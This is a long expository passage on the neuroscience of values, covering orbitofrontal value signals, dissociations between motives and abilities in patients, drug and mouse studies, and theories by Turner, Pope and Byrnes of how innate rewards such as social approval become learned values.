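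This shows that a neuron can combine two rewards into one response that matches the animal's preferences. But a neuron that tracked preference would do the same, and Hayden and Niv want evidence that goes beyond a match with preference. The usual juice task also partly tests whether neurons combine values, because it shows an offer as a number of coloured squares, and the firing of value cells rises roughly in a straight line with value. Two squares therefore raise firing about twice as much as one. But the monkeys are well practised with those displays and may have learned each one separately, so a fair test needs combinations that are new to them.

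### Switching the region off

If choices depend on values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex, animals should choose badly without them. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this in rats that chose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets. They used light to silence the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex while the rats looked at the options, and this had no effect on their choices. The same laboratory had already silenced the outer part with the same result.

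Peer reviewers asked whether the silencing had worked. Gardner and colleagues pointed out that it made the same rats give up slightly sooner in another task, where each pellet took more effort to earn than the last. They found no effect on choice in the early, middle or late part of about eight weeks of testing.

One reviewer suggested that the region might matter only when an animal compares things it hasn't compared before, as some studies of monkeys and people indicate. Gardner and colleagues looked at roughly the first 30% of each session, when the rats might not have seen a pair of flavours for weeks. They still found no effect, but they agreed that this wasn't a fair test, since the rats had met every pair in training.

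Other laboratories have found large effects. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices. The exchange rate between the juices shifted erratically and choices became much noisier, partly because the mice fell back on habits such as licking on the same side every time. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a nearby part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected part of the striatum to perform a similar task.

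The difference may come from the species, the exact location or the amount of training. Even the positive results don't prove that the region computes values in a common currency, because an animal would also choose badly if it lost track of which juice was which or what stage the task had reached.

### Thirst all over the brain

Value signals are also found outside the orbitofrontal cortex. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites reports of them in numerous regions. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that value signals in those regions serve other purposes, while the choice between goods takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex.

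Some evidence suggests that different regions do different jobs. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared the orbitofrontal cortex with the cingulate, a region further back and near the midline, in the same monkeys and task. A similar share of cells in each region responded to the task. But the cingulate cells didn't seem to represent the value of each offer. They represented the value of what the monkey had chosen and also the eye movement it made, which the orbitofrontal cells did not represent.

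Newer electrodes can record from hundreds of cells at once, which makes it practical to survey most of the brain. In 2019 William Allen and colleagues published recordings of about 24,000 neurons across 34 brain regions in 21 thirsty mice. When a mouse smelled something that meant water was available, activity spread rapidly through its brain. Whether it spread depended on a second pattern of activity, also present in many regions, that changed as the mouse drank its fill.

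In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all use the same task, published a much larger survey of more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas from 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen and got water if they turned it the right way. Signals about the patch were at first limited to fairly few areas, but activity related to movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

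### What a readout shows

Many of these findings depend on decoding. Researchers train a computer program on part of the data, then test whether it can use a region's activity in the rest to work out, say, if the mouse was thirsty. If it does better than chance, the activity contains information about thirst. But the brain may not use that information, just as a car doesn't use the warmth of its bonnet to drive, even though you can feel the bonnet to tell whether someone has just driven it.

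With enough cells, even tiny differences are easy to decode. Suppose thirst changes each cell's average firing by a tenth of the cell's standard deviation, which is a measure of its random variation. If the cells vary independently, the best guess from N of them is right with probability

Φ(0.05 × √N)

The score is 52% for one cell, barely better than a coin toss, but 69% for 100 cells and 94% for 1,000. A high score may therefore reflect the number of cells more than how much any of them matters to the animal.

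The signal may also come from something that accompanies value. A mouse that gets water also licks, so a "reward" response might be a response to moving the tongue. Thirst falls steadily during a session, and alertness may fall too, so activity that seems to track thirst could instead reflect alertness, or an electrode slowly slipping out of place.

Once the mice had drunk enough, Allen and colleagues used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus, and activity across the brain returned to its earlier, thirsty state. Slow changes such as tiredness or a slipping electrode could not explain this reversal. To find out whether a particular region uses the thirst signal, researchers would have to change the signal in that region alone and see what the mouse does differently.

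### Mixed cells and separate sources

Hayden and Niv point out that many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of things, such as the value of an option and the action needed to get it, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Values and knowledge therefore often share individual cells, not just the same patch of cortex. But a brain can still use the two separately.

Take two cells whose firing depends on an option's value, v, and on its side, s, which is 1 for left and −1 for right:

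cell 1 = 10 + 2v + 3s

cell 2 = 10 + 2v − 3s

Neither cell's rate depends on value alone. But a third cell that adds their rates gets 20 + 4v, which depends only on value, and a fourth that subtracts the second rate from the first gets 6s, which depends only on the side. Daniel Kimmel and colleagues reported in 2020 that populations of neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex keep value and choice separable in much this way.

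Damage to shared cells can affect an animal's grasp of both value and position. If cell 2 dies, for example, a rate of 17 in cell 1 could mean an option worth 2 on the left or an option worth 5 on the right. Values and capabilities are therefore intertwined in much of the cortex, in the sense that they share tissue, though this is less true of value and movement in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex.

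Widespread value signals don't imply that reward originates in the cortex. A change in interest rates shows up in the accounts of every bank in a country, even though one committee sets the rate. Similarly, a few groups of cells could determine that water is good for a thirsty animal, and the rest of the brain could then combine that signal with knowledge of smells, places and movements. We should expect value signals to be widespread if many parts of the brain need to use information about the animal's needs.

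The thirst experiment fits this picture well. Signs of thirst appeared all over the brain, but activating cells in one small area was enough to bring them back. The researchers didn't have to reteach the mice which smell meant water.

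## Can values change while abilities stay the same?

A thirsty mouse that drinks its fill soon stops wanting water, but it still remembers where the water is. Values last longer than thirst, so better evidence on whether they can change without abilities changing comes from brain injuries, drugs and differences between people. Injuries and drugs can alter motives for months or for life, and people can also have lasting differences in what motivates them.

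### What a dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists study the mind through the effects of brain damage. They look for dissociations, in which one function fails while another survives. For example, if a patient loses all interest in her work after an injury but does as well as ever on a memory test, her motivation and memory have dissociated.

A single dissociation can be misleading, because the function that survived may need less from the brain. Suppose a healthy person's overall brain health is 1, and that staying interested in work requires at least 0.9 while passing the memory test requires only 0.5. If an injury lowers a patient's brain health to 0.7, she will lose interest in work but still pass the memory test, even though both depend on overall brain health.

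A double dissociation rules this out. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that it requires a second injury with the opposite effect. The classic example is language, where damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. In the invented example, a second patient would have to fail the memory test but stay interested in her work. Her p would then be both below 0.5 and at least 0.9, which is impossible.

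*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof that two scores, C and D, can't both depend only on a single quantity p if patient 2 has the higher C, patient 1 has the higher D, and neither score goes down when p goes up. Patient 2 would need the higher p to have the higher C, but patient 1 would need the higher p to have the higher D.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate module for each function, though people often think it does. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* describes a memory model with no separate modules for words and places, which researchers could still fit to a double dissociation between the two. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also emerge in networks that spread each function over many units. A double dissociation between values and abilities would therefore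 answer this section's question by showing that each can change without the other, even though it wouldn't show that they occupy different tissue.

Half of that double dissociation, losing an ability but keeping the motive to use it, is easy to find. For example, people whose strokes have damaged their speech often still badly want to talk. It's harder to find people whose motives have changed but whose abilities haven't.

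### Music without pleasure

Some people perceive music normally but take no pleasure in it. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* describes this condition, called specific musical anhedonia. People who have it still enjoy other things, such as food and sex, whereas some people with depression lose the capacity for pleasure in general.

One explanation is that sound doesn't affect the brain's reward areas in the usual way. According to a summary in *Music Therapy for Reduction of Anhedonia*, the nucleus accumbens is less active than usual when people with musical anhedonia listen to music. Its activity is also less closely linked to activity in the right superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes sound. If the hearing areas work normally but have little influence on the accumbens, a person could follow a melody without enjoying it.

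*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* looked for a physical basis in the fibres that connect these areas. BW, who has severe musical anhedonia, had a smaller volume of fibres than usual between the left auditory areas and the left accumbens. Among the controls, differences in these connections also correlated with how rewarding people found music.

The anatomy is not so clear, though. BW's fibres had a higher score on fractional anisotropy, a measure of how strongly water in tissue moves in one direction, so "weak connection" isn't quite accurate. The fibres were also on the left, whereas the scans of brain activity implicated the right. And the difference in the fibres could be a result of the condition as well as a cause, since someone who gets no pleasure from music probably listens to less of it.

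Musical anhedonia may also be narrower than its name suggests. According to the title of the 2025 study on moving to music, the pleasurable urge to move was unchanged in people with the condition. The same laboratory had earlier linked pleasure in music mainly to the accumbens, and the urge to move mainly to the putamen and caudate, other parts of the striatum. Even an ordinary value like a love of music may therefore combine several responses, and a person can have one without another.

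These studies compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one person's motives change. The best evidence on that comes from the effects of drugs.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes movement slow and difficult. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors. In 2000 a report described patients on dopamine treatment who had begun to gamble compulsively.

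*The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being punctual, cautious and rigid, with little taste for novelty. Yet it puts their rate of pathological gambling at 1.7% to 6.1%, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9% to 2.5% in the general public. The ranges overlap, so the average difference may be modest.

People can develop other new motives besides gambling. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of people with Parkinson's had at least one impulse control behaviour. Binge eating affected 23.2%, compulsive shopping 15.1%, hypersexuality 11.7% and pathological gambling 4.2%. All these behaviours were more common in people taking dopamine agonists than in people who had never taken them, and most were also more common in current users than in people who had stopped.

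A survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible. People who develop Parkinson's young are more prone to gambling, and they may also be more likely to take agonists. But *Parkinson's Disease*, an article on these impulse control disorders, reports that the disorders are uncommon in untreated patients and that people who take agonists for other illnesses also have a high risk. Both facts are hard to explain without the drugs. Most people on the drugs never develop a disorder, though, so the effect must also depend on something about the person.

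A retired accountant who starts gambling after taking a dopamine agonist can presumably still drive to the casino, count his money and remember the rules of poker. But it's less clear that all his abilities are intact. An impulse control disorder is usually defined as a failure to resist an urge to do something harmful, and resisting urges is itself a skill. The drug might also interfere with learning. By keeping dopamine receptors active, it could hide the usual dip in dopamine when an expected reward doesn't come, so that he learns less from each loss. His gambling would then reflect a fault in learning more than a new love of risk.

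### Drinking less on a weight-loss drug

A newer group of drugs, which includes semaglutide, seems to weaken the motive to drink alcohol. These drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone made by the small intestine and parts of the brain, and they treat diabetes and obesity. Some people who took them for those conditions reported that they had lost interest in alcohol.

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 48 adults who weren't trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half got weekly low-dose semaglutide injections and half got a placebo. Before and near the end of treatment, participants came to a laboratory where they could drink their favourite alcoholic drink for two hours or earn money by delaying it. Those on semaglutide drank less, with a standardised effect of −0.48 (the researchers count 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large).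 But only 25 people had complete data for this comparison, because some chose not to drink at all.

In daily life, the semaglutide group reported less craving (−0.39) and fewer drinks on the days they drank (−0.41). The effect on average drinks per calendar day was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.27), and the drug didn't change how many days people drank. In the laboratory, people on semaglutide seemed to slow their drinking earlier in the session, which the researchers compare to feeling full. So the drug may have reduced people's desire to keep drinking more than their desire to start.

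Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with higher doses, reported in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. They studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and were seeking help with their drinking. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The researchers offered everyone talking therapy, and after 26 weeks the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment for drinking at the start, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. This is an effect size of 0.57, a little over half a standard deviation. Craving, scored from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

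Many participants could probably guess which treatment they had, since 57% of the semaglutide group felt nauseous compared with 7% of the placebo group. Their guesses could have influenced how much drinking they reported. But a chemical marker of alcohol use in their blood, which their guesses couldn't easily have influenced, also fell in the semaglutide group and not in the placebo group.

In a third trial, reported in Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026), 50 adults took either semaglutide pills or a placebo for eight weeks. The two groups reported similar craving when they held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes in the laboratory. But people on semaglutide craved alcohol less in daily life and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. The researchers wondered whether a single question was enough to measure craving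 in the laboratory.

It isn't clear how specific the effect is. In the Copenhagen trial, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, so the drug might simply reduce the appetite for calories, including those in alcohol. But epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the pill reduced drinking without weight loss, and that it also reduced cannabis use among the 11 people who used cannabis. The results for tobacco conflict. Hendershot and colleagues found a larger fall in smoking with semaglutide among 13 smokers, while Klausen and colleagues found no difference among 31.

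Neither of the two injection trials had a test of memory or reasoning among its listed outcomes, so we can only assume that people who drank less could still do their jobs and find their way home.

It's also debatable whether the drug changed anyone's values. The Copenhagen patients had come for treatment, so they already wanted to drink less. Semaglutide weakened an urge that conflicted with what they cared about. Hendershot's participants had no plan to drink less, so their case looks more like a change in what they wanted, though a small one.

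### The accountant who couldn't choose a restaurant

Brain injuries can have much larger effects on character. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his face and skull. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he had no problems with movement, speech, memory or intelligence afterwards, but he no longer seemed to care about other people's feelings or about honouring his commitments. His sense of what things were worth also changed. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes an early description that says he "would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles" from an old river bed.

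Doctors studied a more recent patient, EVR, in much more detail. He had been a successful accountant, happily married with two children, when surgeons removed a large tumour and damaged the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that afterwards his intellect and memory were above average and he did very well on many psychological tests. Yet he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, as he went through each one's menu and seating plan.

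EVR still knew how to behave. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* stresses that he had learned the usual social rules and followed them for most of his life. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio studied a patient with this kind of damage in 1991, they found that he had kept his social knowledge, including what people ought to do, but it no longer guided him.

Other patients show a similar gap between judging and doing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that people with ventromedial damage were willing to say that one should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others, apparently because the idea upset them less than it upsets most people. But in the ultimatum game, where players can accept a share of real money or reject it so that nobody gets anything, such patients were more likely than others to reject unfair offers. If the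 damage had only dulled their emotions, they should have calmly taken the money. The patients' answers about imaginary cases were therefore a poor guide to how they would act with money at stake.

EVR's test scores suggest that his values changed while his abilities stayed the same, and *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* says that adults with damage like his typically have normal language, memory and general intelligence. But on an intelligence test, the examiner decides which questions matter and what counts as a right answer, and the patient only has to work out the answers. A person choosing a restaurant has to decide for himself what matters. If EVR couldn't tell how much a good menu mattered compared with a good table, more facts about either wouldn't help, however well he reasoned about them.

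So EVR lost the ability to weigh options and settle on one, which the tests didn't measure. That ability depends on caring about some outcomes more than others. He doesn't seem to be someone who pursued new goals as skilfully as his old ones.

We should also be careful about generalizing from one or two people. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* explains that neuropsychologists often rely on single cases because no two patients have identical injuries, so a group average may describe only some of the group's members, or none. But a single patient may have been unusual before the injury, and the damage from a large tumour isn't limited to one area.

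### Mice that starve beside food

The cases so far mostly involve one motive, or a change in how people weigh several. Removing dopamine affects nearly everything an animal does.

*Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes mice that Zhou and Palmiter bred to be unable to make dopamine, by deleting the gene for an enzyme needed to produce it. The mice seemed normal at birth, but they gradually moved and ate less, and they died at about three weeks, starving even with food beside them. When researchers gave such mice L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, the mice ate normally and survived, although dopamine in the striatum reached only 10% of its usual level.

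The obvious interpretation is that the mice could eat but didn't want to. Some evidence supports this, and it fits the theory that dopamine drives "wanting". But the mice hadn't lost all their preferences. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* notes that they still strongly preferred sugar water to plain water.

A later study, *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, observed mice after their L-DOPA had worn off. Even 72 hours after the last dose, they started about as many meals as normal mice and spent about as long on them, but they ate less. The researchers concluded that the mice were still motivated to eat. They had to use a soft gel as food because the mice had trouble with hard pellets. So part of the problem may be chewing and swallowing efficiently, and we can't treat these mice as animals with intact skills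 and no desire to eat.

### People who stop acting

The nearest human equivalent is akinetic mutism, in which people are awake and follow things with their eyes but hardly ever move or speak of their own accord. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* places it at the severe end of a range of motivational disorders. People at the milder end miss appointments, stop taking their medicine and don't go back to work.

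Some abilities survive. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* mentions that a patient who lies still all day may swat a fly, or pick up a ringing phone and answer it. The phone seems to work somewhat like the examiner in an intelligence test, because it gives the patient a reason to act that they can't produce alone.

Recoveries are even better evidence. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who developed the condition after bleeding in the brain and recovered quickly. Scans showed no lasting damage to the cingulate, which is often injured in such cases, and the researchers suspect that swelling had temporarily stopped it working. The patients could not have relearned a language so quickly, so their ability to speak must have survived while they were silent.

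Dopamine can also be involved in akinetic mutism. *Case report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 19-year-old man who developed the condition after an operation to drain fluid from his brain. L-DOPA improved his condition dramatically. But he also had severe symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease, so the drug may have made it easier for him to move as well as increasing his motivation.

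*Differential Diagnosis of Akinetic Mutism and Disorder of Consciousness* warns that soon after an injury, doctors can find it hard to tell whether a patient has akinetic mutism, and so lacks the drive to respond, or isn't fully conscious. It links akinetic mutism to damage on both sides of the brain, in a circuit that runs from the frontal cortex through the striatum and thalamus. Injuries that large can easily affect perception and thought as well as motivation.

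### Losing one motive and losing them all

In adults, then, a change in one motive can leave most abilities intact. Someone who doesn't enjoy music can still recognise a tune, and a drinker who craves alcohol less doesn't seem to lose any skills. This counts against the claim that damage to wanting always damages knowledge. The evidence is better for music than for alcohol, because the alcohol trials didn't measure what participants could still do.

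Patients and mice that lose nearly all motivation do almost nothing, but they too seem to retain much of what they have learned. A patient who is silent for weeks and then talks had kept the ability to speak without using it. In practice, keeping an unused ability may not matter much, because someone who never acts on their knowledge achieves as little as someone without any.

EVR's case is the hardest to reconcile with a complete separation between values and abilities. Remembering facts and solving set problems may not need many values, but deciding what to do with a free evening does. The more open-ended a task is, the more likely damage to values will look like a loss of ability.

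These cases show that motives can grow or shrink while the mind goes on working, but none of these people exchanged one lasting value for another while keeping everything else. The gamblers come closest, though many of them were probably fighting their new urge, and in the other cases most motives weakened or disappeared. So the evidence doesn't show that a woman would be as competent as before if her love for her children were replaced with a love of counting sand.

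### Skills that nobody practised

All the adults in these cases had acquired their skills before their motives changed. Children are still acquiring theirs, and what they want affects what they practise.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each piano lesson closes a fraction α of the gap between a child's present skill and mastery, which counts as 1. After n lessons,

skill = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

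Let α be 0.01. A child who loves the piano and practises five times a week will have 260 sessions in a year and reach a skill of about 0.93. An equally talented child who practises once a week will have 52 sessions and reach about 0.41. If both children then lose all interest in music, their skills stay the same under the formula, which ignores forgetting. If they had lost interest a year earlier, both would have stayed near 0.

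The real gap could be wider, because practice tends to become more rewarding as a player improves. If dopamine also acts as a teaching signal, a young animal without it would lack a reason to practise and would also be less able to learn from practice.

Early brain injuries are consistent with this. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, which persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. The damage also interferes with the development of moral judgment. EVR, by contrast, had lived an ordinary social life for decades before his brain damage, and he still knew the rules he broke. One explanation is that a child who isn't moved by other people's approval or distress has little reason to learn what causes them.

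But the injury may also have destroyed tissue that the child needed to learn social rules, regardless of what the child wanted. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need children who can learn these rules but don't care about them, or the reverse, and an injury doesn't reliably affect only one of the two. Early injuries of this kind are also rare.

Some abilities depend much less than others on early motivation. The mice without dopamine had eaten too little almost from birth, but they ate normally once they got L-DOPA, perhaps because genes supply much of the skill of eating. People have to learn to play the piano or keep a company's accounts. Someone who stops caring about either at fifty can stay good at it for years, but would probably never have become good without caring about something that made the practice worthwhile, even if only a parent's praise.

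## How do innate rewards become a person's values?

A parent's praise can get a child to practise the piano only if the child already cares about praise. Caring about praise is harder to explain than hunger, because genes can build a sensor for low blood sugar, but no sense organ detects being admired.

Suppose a seven-year-old called Nina moves to a new school and makes friends with a boy called Omar. Within a few months she cares a great deal about what he thinks of her. She had to learn who Omar is, what a friend is, and what it means for someone to approve of her. Each child's cortex stores such concepts differently, depending on the child's experience, so Nina's genes couldn't have specified in advance which cells should trigger a reward.

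### Concepts without an address

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, bases an argument about human values on this problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write a program to find that concept before training, because nobody knows where in the network it will form or how it will be represented. For similar reasons, Turner thinks genes can't build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, so they can't make people fear death that way. He says the same about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner, and someone else's higher status.

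Like Byrnes, Turner makes an exception for the senses. Genes could connect the optic nerve to a crude detector for cute faces, and the detector to reward. Turner concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery and learning does the rest. This is close to the 2024 commenter's claim that the value generators are simple and general.

He admits that evolution might have found a way to locate learned concepts, but thinks this is unlikely. He first guessed that the chance was below 4%, raised his guess to about 8% after talking with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3%.

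Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, described the same puzzle in Dwarkesh Patel's late 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, since genes can connect smell sensors to dopamine neurons. But there is no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to work it out from a lot of information. Even so, people reliably care about it, including people with serious emotional problems. Sutskever thinks these desires evolved fairly recently, and said he knew of no good hypothesis about how.

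He considered the idea that each concept forms in much the same place in everyone's brain, so genes could make activity in that place rewarding. He rejected it because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions, all in the remaining half. Turner rejects it because people born blind still care about others. He argues that their concept of a person must form somewhere quite different, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss it.

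The evidence from blindness is weaker than Turner suggests because, as Makin and Krakauer argue, the brain processes some kinds of content in the same place whether or not a person can see. But even if genes could locate the region that handles faces or bodies, that region would handle those of enemies as well as friends. A circuit that monitored only where activity occurred couldn't distinguish Omar's approval from his contempt.

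### Crude detectors as guides

Genes might not need to encode a concept's location, though, if the brain can find that location during life. In one method, which a reader of Turner's essay called proxy matching, a simple innate circuit roughly identifies the target early in development, and the learned circuit that best matches the innate one gradually takes over.

In imprinting, a newly hatched gosling follows something that roughly fits the description of a mother, such as a large moving object nearby, and then learns what that particular object looks like. A gosling that hatches in front of a person may therefore follow the person instead.

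Another reader pointed out that living things were seeking food and avoiding danger long before they had brains. Evolution could have kept those old control systems and connected the learning brain to them through bodily signals such as hunger. Turner said this history made him less certain, but he didn't see how bodily signals would make it easier to specify love for one's family. He also thought family was one of the easier cases, because some of a child's relatives are usually close enough to see or hear.

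There is good evidence for crude social detectors. Newborn babies follow a simple face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled version of it. A few dark blobs in roughly the right arrangement are enough to produce this preference, so it doesn't require a concept of a face. The newly hatched chicks that preferred a screen showing two hens moving towards each other probably relied on a similarly crude detector.

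Detectors like these may direct attention instead of producing a full emotion. According to a comment on Turner's essay, newer research suggests that people innately tend to notice snake-like and spider-like shapes, which makes them more likely to learn to fear snakes and spiders. Psychologists once thought the fear itself was innate.

A behaviour that appears early or is widespread may not be innate. Konrad Lorenz thought chicks were born with a tendency to peck, but Daniel Lehrman argued in the 1950s that pecking develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Turner cites this as one reason for lowering his estimate to 3%. A reader gave another example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. In a study of 16 societies, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, whereas San foragers in the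 Kalahari weren't fooled. If this illusion depends on where people grow up, a child's interest in approval might too.

### Rewarded by a smile

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that people's values are made of shards. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile.

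Suppose Nina tells a joke at lunch and Omar smiles. Her reward system responds to the smile, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to sit next to him and thinking of the joke. The rat learned to press its lever in much the same way. When Nina sees Omar the next day, she is more likely to have those thoughts again. As she gets to know him, her brain also strengthens thoughts about what he finds funny, because they lead to smiles too.

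Eventually Nina has a friendship shard that makes her more likely to choose plans in which Omar is pleased with her. Shard theorists call this influence "bidding" for plans. If she has to choose between Omar's game and a biscuit, one shard pushes her towards the game and another towards the biscuit. Her choice depends partly on where she is and what she has just seen, so she might care about Omar's opinion much more at school than at home.

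The essay *Shard theory*, which compares the theory with psychology research, describes an experiment that supports this emphasis on context. People searched for circles of particular colours and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours later caught their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

In shard theory, little is innate except the learning rules, the brain's rough architecture, and some basic rewards. But the example begins with a smile that is already rewarding, which still needs explaining. Perhaps Nina's parents smiled when they fed and hugged her, so she learned to value smiles as signs of food and comfort. In that case, smiles that don't lead to either should lose their appeal. Under the rat's learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.2, the value of a smile would fall from 1 to about 0.11 after ten smiles without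 food or comfort.

Some sign of approval seems more likely to be innately rewarding than to get its value only from the rewards that come with it, because people often want approval from those who will never give them anything else. Other rewards that friends bring, such as games, might still keep the value of a smile high. If a sign of approval is innately rewarding, shard theory needs to explain how the brain detects it.

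*Shard theory* also objects that people learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them. If Nina came to care about honesty only because she had heard stories about honest people, and was never rewarded for honesty or for listening, that would count against a theory based on reinforcement. The essay adds that a dog with a person's experiences would end up with very different values. Pope and Turner could reply that dogs have different basic rewards, but that would attribute more of the result to the reward function and less to general learning.

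### From eye contact to approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tries to fill the gap. He accepts that everything Nina knows about Omar is at first unlabelled data to her innate circuits, and he has wanted to know since 2019 how such data could trigger innate social reactions. In his theory, a child like Nina comes to want approval in several steps.

In the first step, crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them responds, it switches on a signal that means, roughly, that Nina is thinking about another person. At this stage the signal works only when someone else is present.

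Next, a circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor learns which of Nina's learned concepts tend to be active when the signal comes on. It gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the active concepts. When the total is wrong, it corrects those weights.

Suppose Nina is sometimes in the playground with Omar and sometimes there alone. The signal is 1 when she is with Omar and 0 when she is alone. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2.

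| Situation | Prediction | Error | New weight for Omar | New weight for playground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Omar | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Alone | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| With Omar | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Alone | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If this continues, the weight for Omar approaches 1 and the weight for the playground approaches 0. Nina's brain has then learned which cells represent Omar, although her genes contained nothing about him. Byrnes thinks the predictor's output can then switch on the signal by itself, so Nina can react to the thought of Omar when he isn't there.

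The third step is to work out how Omar feels. Other predictors have learned to recognise Nina's own pleasure from activity in her cortex. Byrnes suggests that when the signal for another person comes on, Nina's attention moves away from her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. If her cortex represents pleasure at that moment, it is probably because Omar looks pleased, so the steering subsystem can treat the pleasure as his.

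The result then depends on whether Nina's brain classes Omar as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes gives diagrams instead of an equation, but we can approximate his circuit as

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

where friendship is negative for an enemy and pleasure is negative for someone who is unhappy. If importance is 0.5, friendship is 0.8 and Omar's pleasure is 0.5, Nina gets a reward of 0.2. If she likes her teacher just as much but their encounters feel twice as important, the same amount of pleasure gives a reward of 0.4. A bully with a friendship score of −0.8 gives her a reward of −0.2 when he is pleased and 0.2 when he is equally displeased, with importance at 0.5. The circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite.

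So far Nina wants Omar to be happy, but not necessarily to approve of her. Byrnes attributes the wish for approval to eye contact, which triggers the circuit especially strongly. Someone who makes eye contact with Nina is usually thinking about her, so her brain tends to reward her when Omar is pleased with her, and she learns to want his approval. A child who responded strongly to eye contact but barely noticed people in the distance would get most of this reward from being liked, and might end up with a strong wish for approval but less compassion.

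In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward. Sympathy and approval rewards apply to friends, while schadenfreude and provocation rewards apply to enemies.

### From approval to honesty

A wish for approval could lead to more abstract values. If Omar admires honest people, Nina can win his approval by being honest. But a reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval explains why people follow rules better than why they punish others for breaking them. Unless people already punish rule-breakers, nobody would expect to win approval by punishing them.

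Byrnes answered that punishment could begin for other reasons. Suppose two sisters want different things for dinner and their parents have to choose one meal. Each sister is making the other's evening worse, so each may begin to see the other as an enemy and get angry. Other people notice that anger usually shows what someone cares about, so Nina can show Omar that she values honesty by getting angry with a cheat. This is plausible, but it is a story about how norms might develop, and Byrnes hasn't worked out how the brain updates its judgment of who is an enemy.

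Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but less so about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the friend and enemy neurons, which he suspects are among hundreds of small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that researchers haven't studied. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the paper, he still calls his answer a sketch.

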